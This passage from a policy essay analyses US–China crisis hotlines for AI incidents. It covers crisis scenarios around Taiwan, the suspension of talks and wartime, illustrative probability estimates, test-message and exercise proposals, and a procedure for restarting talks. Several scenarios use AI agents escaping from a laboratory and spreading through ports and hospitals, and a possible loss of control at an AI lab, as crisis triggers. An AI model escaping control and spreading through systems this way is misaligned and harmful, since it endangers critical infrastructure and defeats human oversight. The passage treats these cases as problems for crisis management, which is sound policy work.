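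The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes another Taiwan Strait game, in which human players in the role of the US National Security Council consistently tried to raise the stakes. An AI system playing the same role was more defensive. One game is weak evidence of how real presidents would act, but it is a reason not to assume that people under pressure will wait for more facts.

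In this scenario Trump waits a day. If he had instead ordered a cyberattack on Chinese ports at 6 a.m., the alert line could not have stopped him.

#### After the first day

On Day 13, Chinese engineers find the same agents in a logistics company near Shanghai. Beijing now faces the same problem as the Pentagon, because admitting the infection would reveal a weakness during its own exercise. It sends a two-sentence message through the relay that reports a technical match and denies ordering the attack.

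Many Americans will not believe the denial. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) about an unofficial tabletop exercise in which an algorithm's mistake caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The participants quickly realized that nobody would believe that explanation in a tense relationship. The official thought that making it believable would take an immense amount of earlier work on safety standards and openness.

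The technical match is more useful than the denial because American engineers can check it against samples from the third country. It makes it less likely that the incident was a Chinese government attack but does not rule that out, since a careful attacker might infect one of its own companies as cover.

By Day 15 members of Congress want the president to blame Beijing. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state, so if Washington made a formal accusation, its lawyers might conclude that the line no longer covered the ports, even though the agents were still spreading. The two governments should agree beforehand to keep sharing technical facts on the line whatever either side says about blame. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* gives similar general advice, to divide large disputes into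 smaller, more manageable ones.

The slower channels start to matter in the second month. The Track 2 group can study how the agents spread, because both governments have published the signs by then. Officials in Vietnam can discuss why the receipt was late, but neither group can reopen the AI Dialogue.

This version is fairly lucky, because with the invented numbers above, no notice gets through in about a third of crises. Washington's fallback should be a public advisory listing the same technical signs, which Chinese engineers could read without anyone's permission. The attackers could read it too, so Washington should publish it only after both private routes have failed.

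### If Washington freezes first

In a scenario with a different order of events, the agents reach the ports before any arms sale or exercise. Within two days, American newspapers report that the agents run on a Chinese model. Trump suspends the AI Dialogue, and the White House tells agencies to stop contact with Chinese officials on AI.

The weak point is now the American duty office. A week later, the Cyberspace Administration sends a notice that AI agents from a Chinese laboratory have escaped and may reach American hospitals. A binding agreement requires the American officer to acknowledge the notice, but a newer order forbids contact. Most officers in that position would consult a lawyer before replying. The order should therefore exempt the alert line in its first paragraph, and the State Department should keep a draft order that already includes that paragraph.

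Congress could do more lasting damage than the president, because a president can quickly reverse an order. A clause naming CAISI and modelled on the Wolf Amendment would bind for as long as the yearly spending law that contained it, and Congress could keep renewing it, as it has the original. The administration should brief the relevant committees before any crisis and ask them to include an exception for emergency notices in any such law.

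Beijing would also have to decide whether to keep its side of the channels open. It might respond to an American suspension by closing every channel, which would be a common-cause failure that began in Washington. But it would have little reason to stop warning the United States about escaped Chinese AI agents, since a warning might prevent American retaliation.

### If fighting has begun

Suppose instead that the exercise turns into a real blockade on Day 11, and by Day 12 Chinese and American forces have fired on each other. Swaine (2024), drawing on many years of unofficial US–China talks about crises, argues that strategic competition is making a severe crisis much more likely, so a designer can't dismiss this case.

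The dialogue, the working group and the side meetings stop. Track 2 should stop as well, because a Chinese engineer who took an American's call could go to prison. Only the alert routes have any chance, and the earlier figures are far too hopeful for them. If the chance of a general order rises from 0.25 to 0.7, two routes together give

0.3 × 0.88 = 0.26

Damaged cables and satellites would lower the figure further. The Swiss relay would probably outlast the direct line, because Swiss diplomats could carry a paper copy to a ministry in each capital.

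Both armed forces would be using AI in cyber operations by then, so accidents would become more likely just as explanations became harder to believe. A notice that an attack on a power grid was a mistake would be nearly useless. The channel might still help with an incident that neither side wanted and both could check, such as AI agents spreading through hospital computer systems in countries outside the war.

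Military commanders would make most of the fast decisions. The Quincy Institute warns that the advantage of moving first makes each side more willing to take large risks. In a war, a rule that people must approve any attack on nuclear command systems would therefore protect both countries better than a telephone line. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that AI competition would not affect the two presidents' understanding on human involvement in major military operations. He was speaking about peacetime competition, though, and a war would put much more strain on that understanding.

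### Keeping the channels ready

All of this depends on dull work in quiet months. The weekly test messages matter most, provided both sides keep the results. Suppose American officials believe, before an alert, that there is a 0.25 chance that Beijing has ordered its duty office to stay silent. If ordinary faults leave one test in 26 unanswered, an unanswered alert raises that chance to

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.038) = 0.90

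If the office usually missed half its tests, the same silence would raise the estimate only to 0.40, and the officials would have learned little. They should treat the calculation with some caution when the incident may have damaged the network. Each side should record the day and hour of every test as well as the reply time, because an office that answers in four minutes on a Tuesday may be empty on a Sunday night.

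Joint exercises can reveal problems that test messages do not. Crisis Group suggested in 2022 that defence dialogues might include joint crisis simulations, which would let each side signal its intentions more clearly and might help both understand what could trigger escalation. For AI, the first exercise should use an easy scenario, perhaps one in which a criminal group attacks hospitals in a third country. The second should involve an incident whose origin is unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* offers a good scenario, in which a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory is followed by signs of foreign interference.

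Beijing will not rehearse a dispute over Taiwan with American officials, so imaginary countries are sensible here too. In one round, the Americans and Chinese should staff each other's desks. In another, the organisers should tell one desk to stay silent without warning the other. The main objection to such exercises is that each side would learn how the other behaves under pressure. Limiting the exercises to duty officers and engineers, with no discussion of retaliation, removes most of that risk. Each government should practise the political decisions on its own.

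The two sides should also agree in advance on how to restart whatever one of them suspends. After the presidents agreed at Woodside in 2023 to resume military talks, the various meetings took between two and ten months to come back. A short procedure could save much of that time:

1. The government that suspends a meeting names a post that will go on receiving routine papers.
2. After 90 days, the heads of the two delegations speak once, about dates only.
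3. Either side may propose a date at any time, and the other answers within 14 days.
4. The first meeting checks the contact lists, reviews late or missed notices and sets the next four dates.
5. Neither side asks for a concession or a joint statement in return for coming back.

The review in the fourth step is close to the consultation after incidents that Godek and Elmgren want from their standing body. Of the steps, Beijing is most likely to resist the fifth, since it has often gained something from reopening talks. The procedure does not cover the alert line, which should never close.

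#### What an outsider can check

Most of this work happens out of sight, and both governments will call the channels a success whether or not they work. But a journalist or a congressional aide can look for several public signs of how well they are working.

| Sign | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each government names the office that staffs the line | Not public |
| A definition of an incident, or a list of examples | Not public |
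| A date for the next session of the AI Dialogue | None announced |
| Agencies that can evaluate models and act on the results | CAISI in Washington; no single equivalent in Beijing |
| A yearly count of tests and typical reply times | None |
| A joint exercise on an AI incident | None announced |

The missing definition matters most in the short run. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so either could misread a technical event as an attack. Agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step matter more later. Without them, Asia Society expects the leaders' endorsement to produce "a channel rather than a process".

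Publishing one reply-time figure a year, without details of individual messages, should be safe enough even though the line is meant to stay quiet. It would also make a slow decline in responsiveness harder to hide.

The next US arms sale to Taiwan will be a better test of the line than any document. If both governments can later confirm that the weekly messages were sent and answered on time during the dispute that followed, the line will have worked in a smaller version of the crisis it is meant for.
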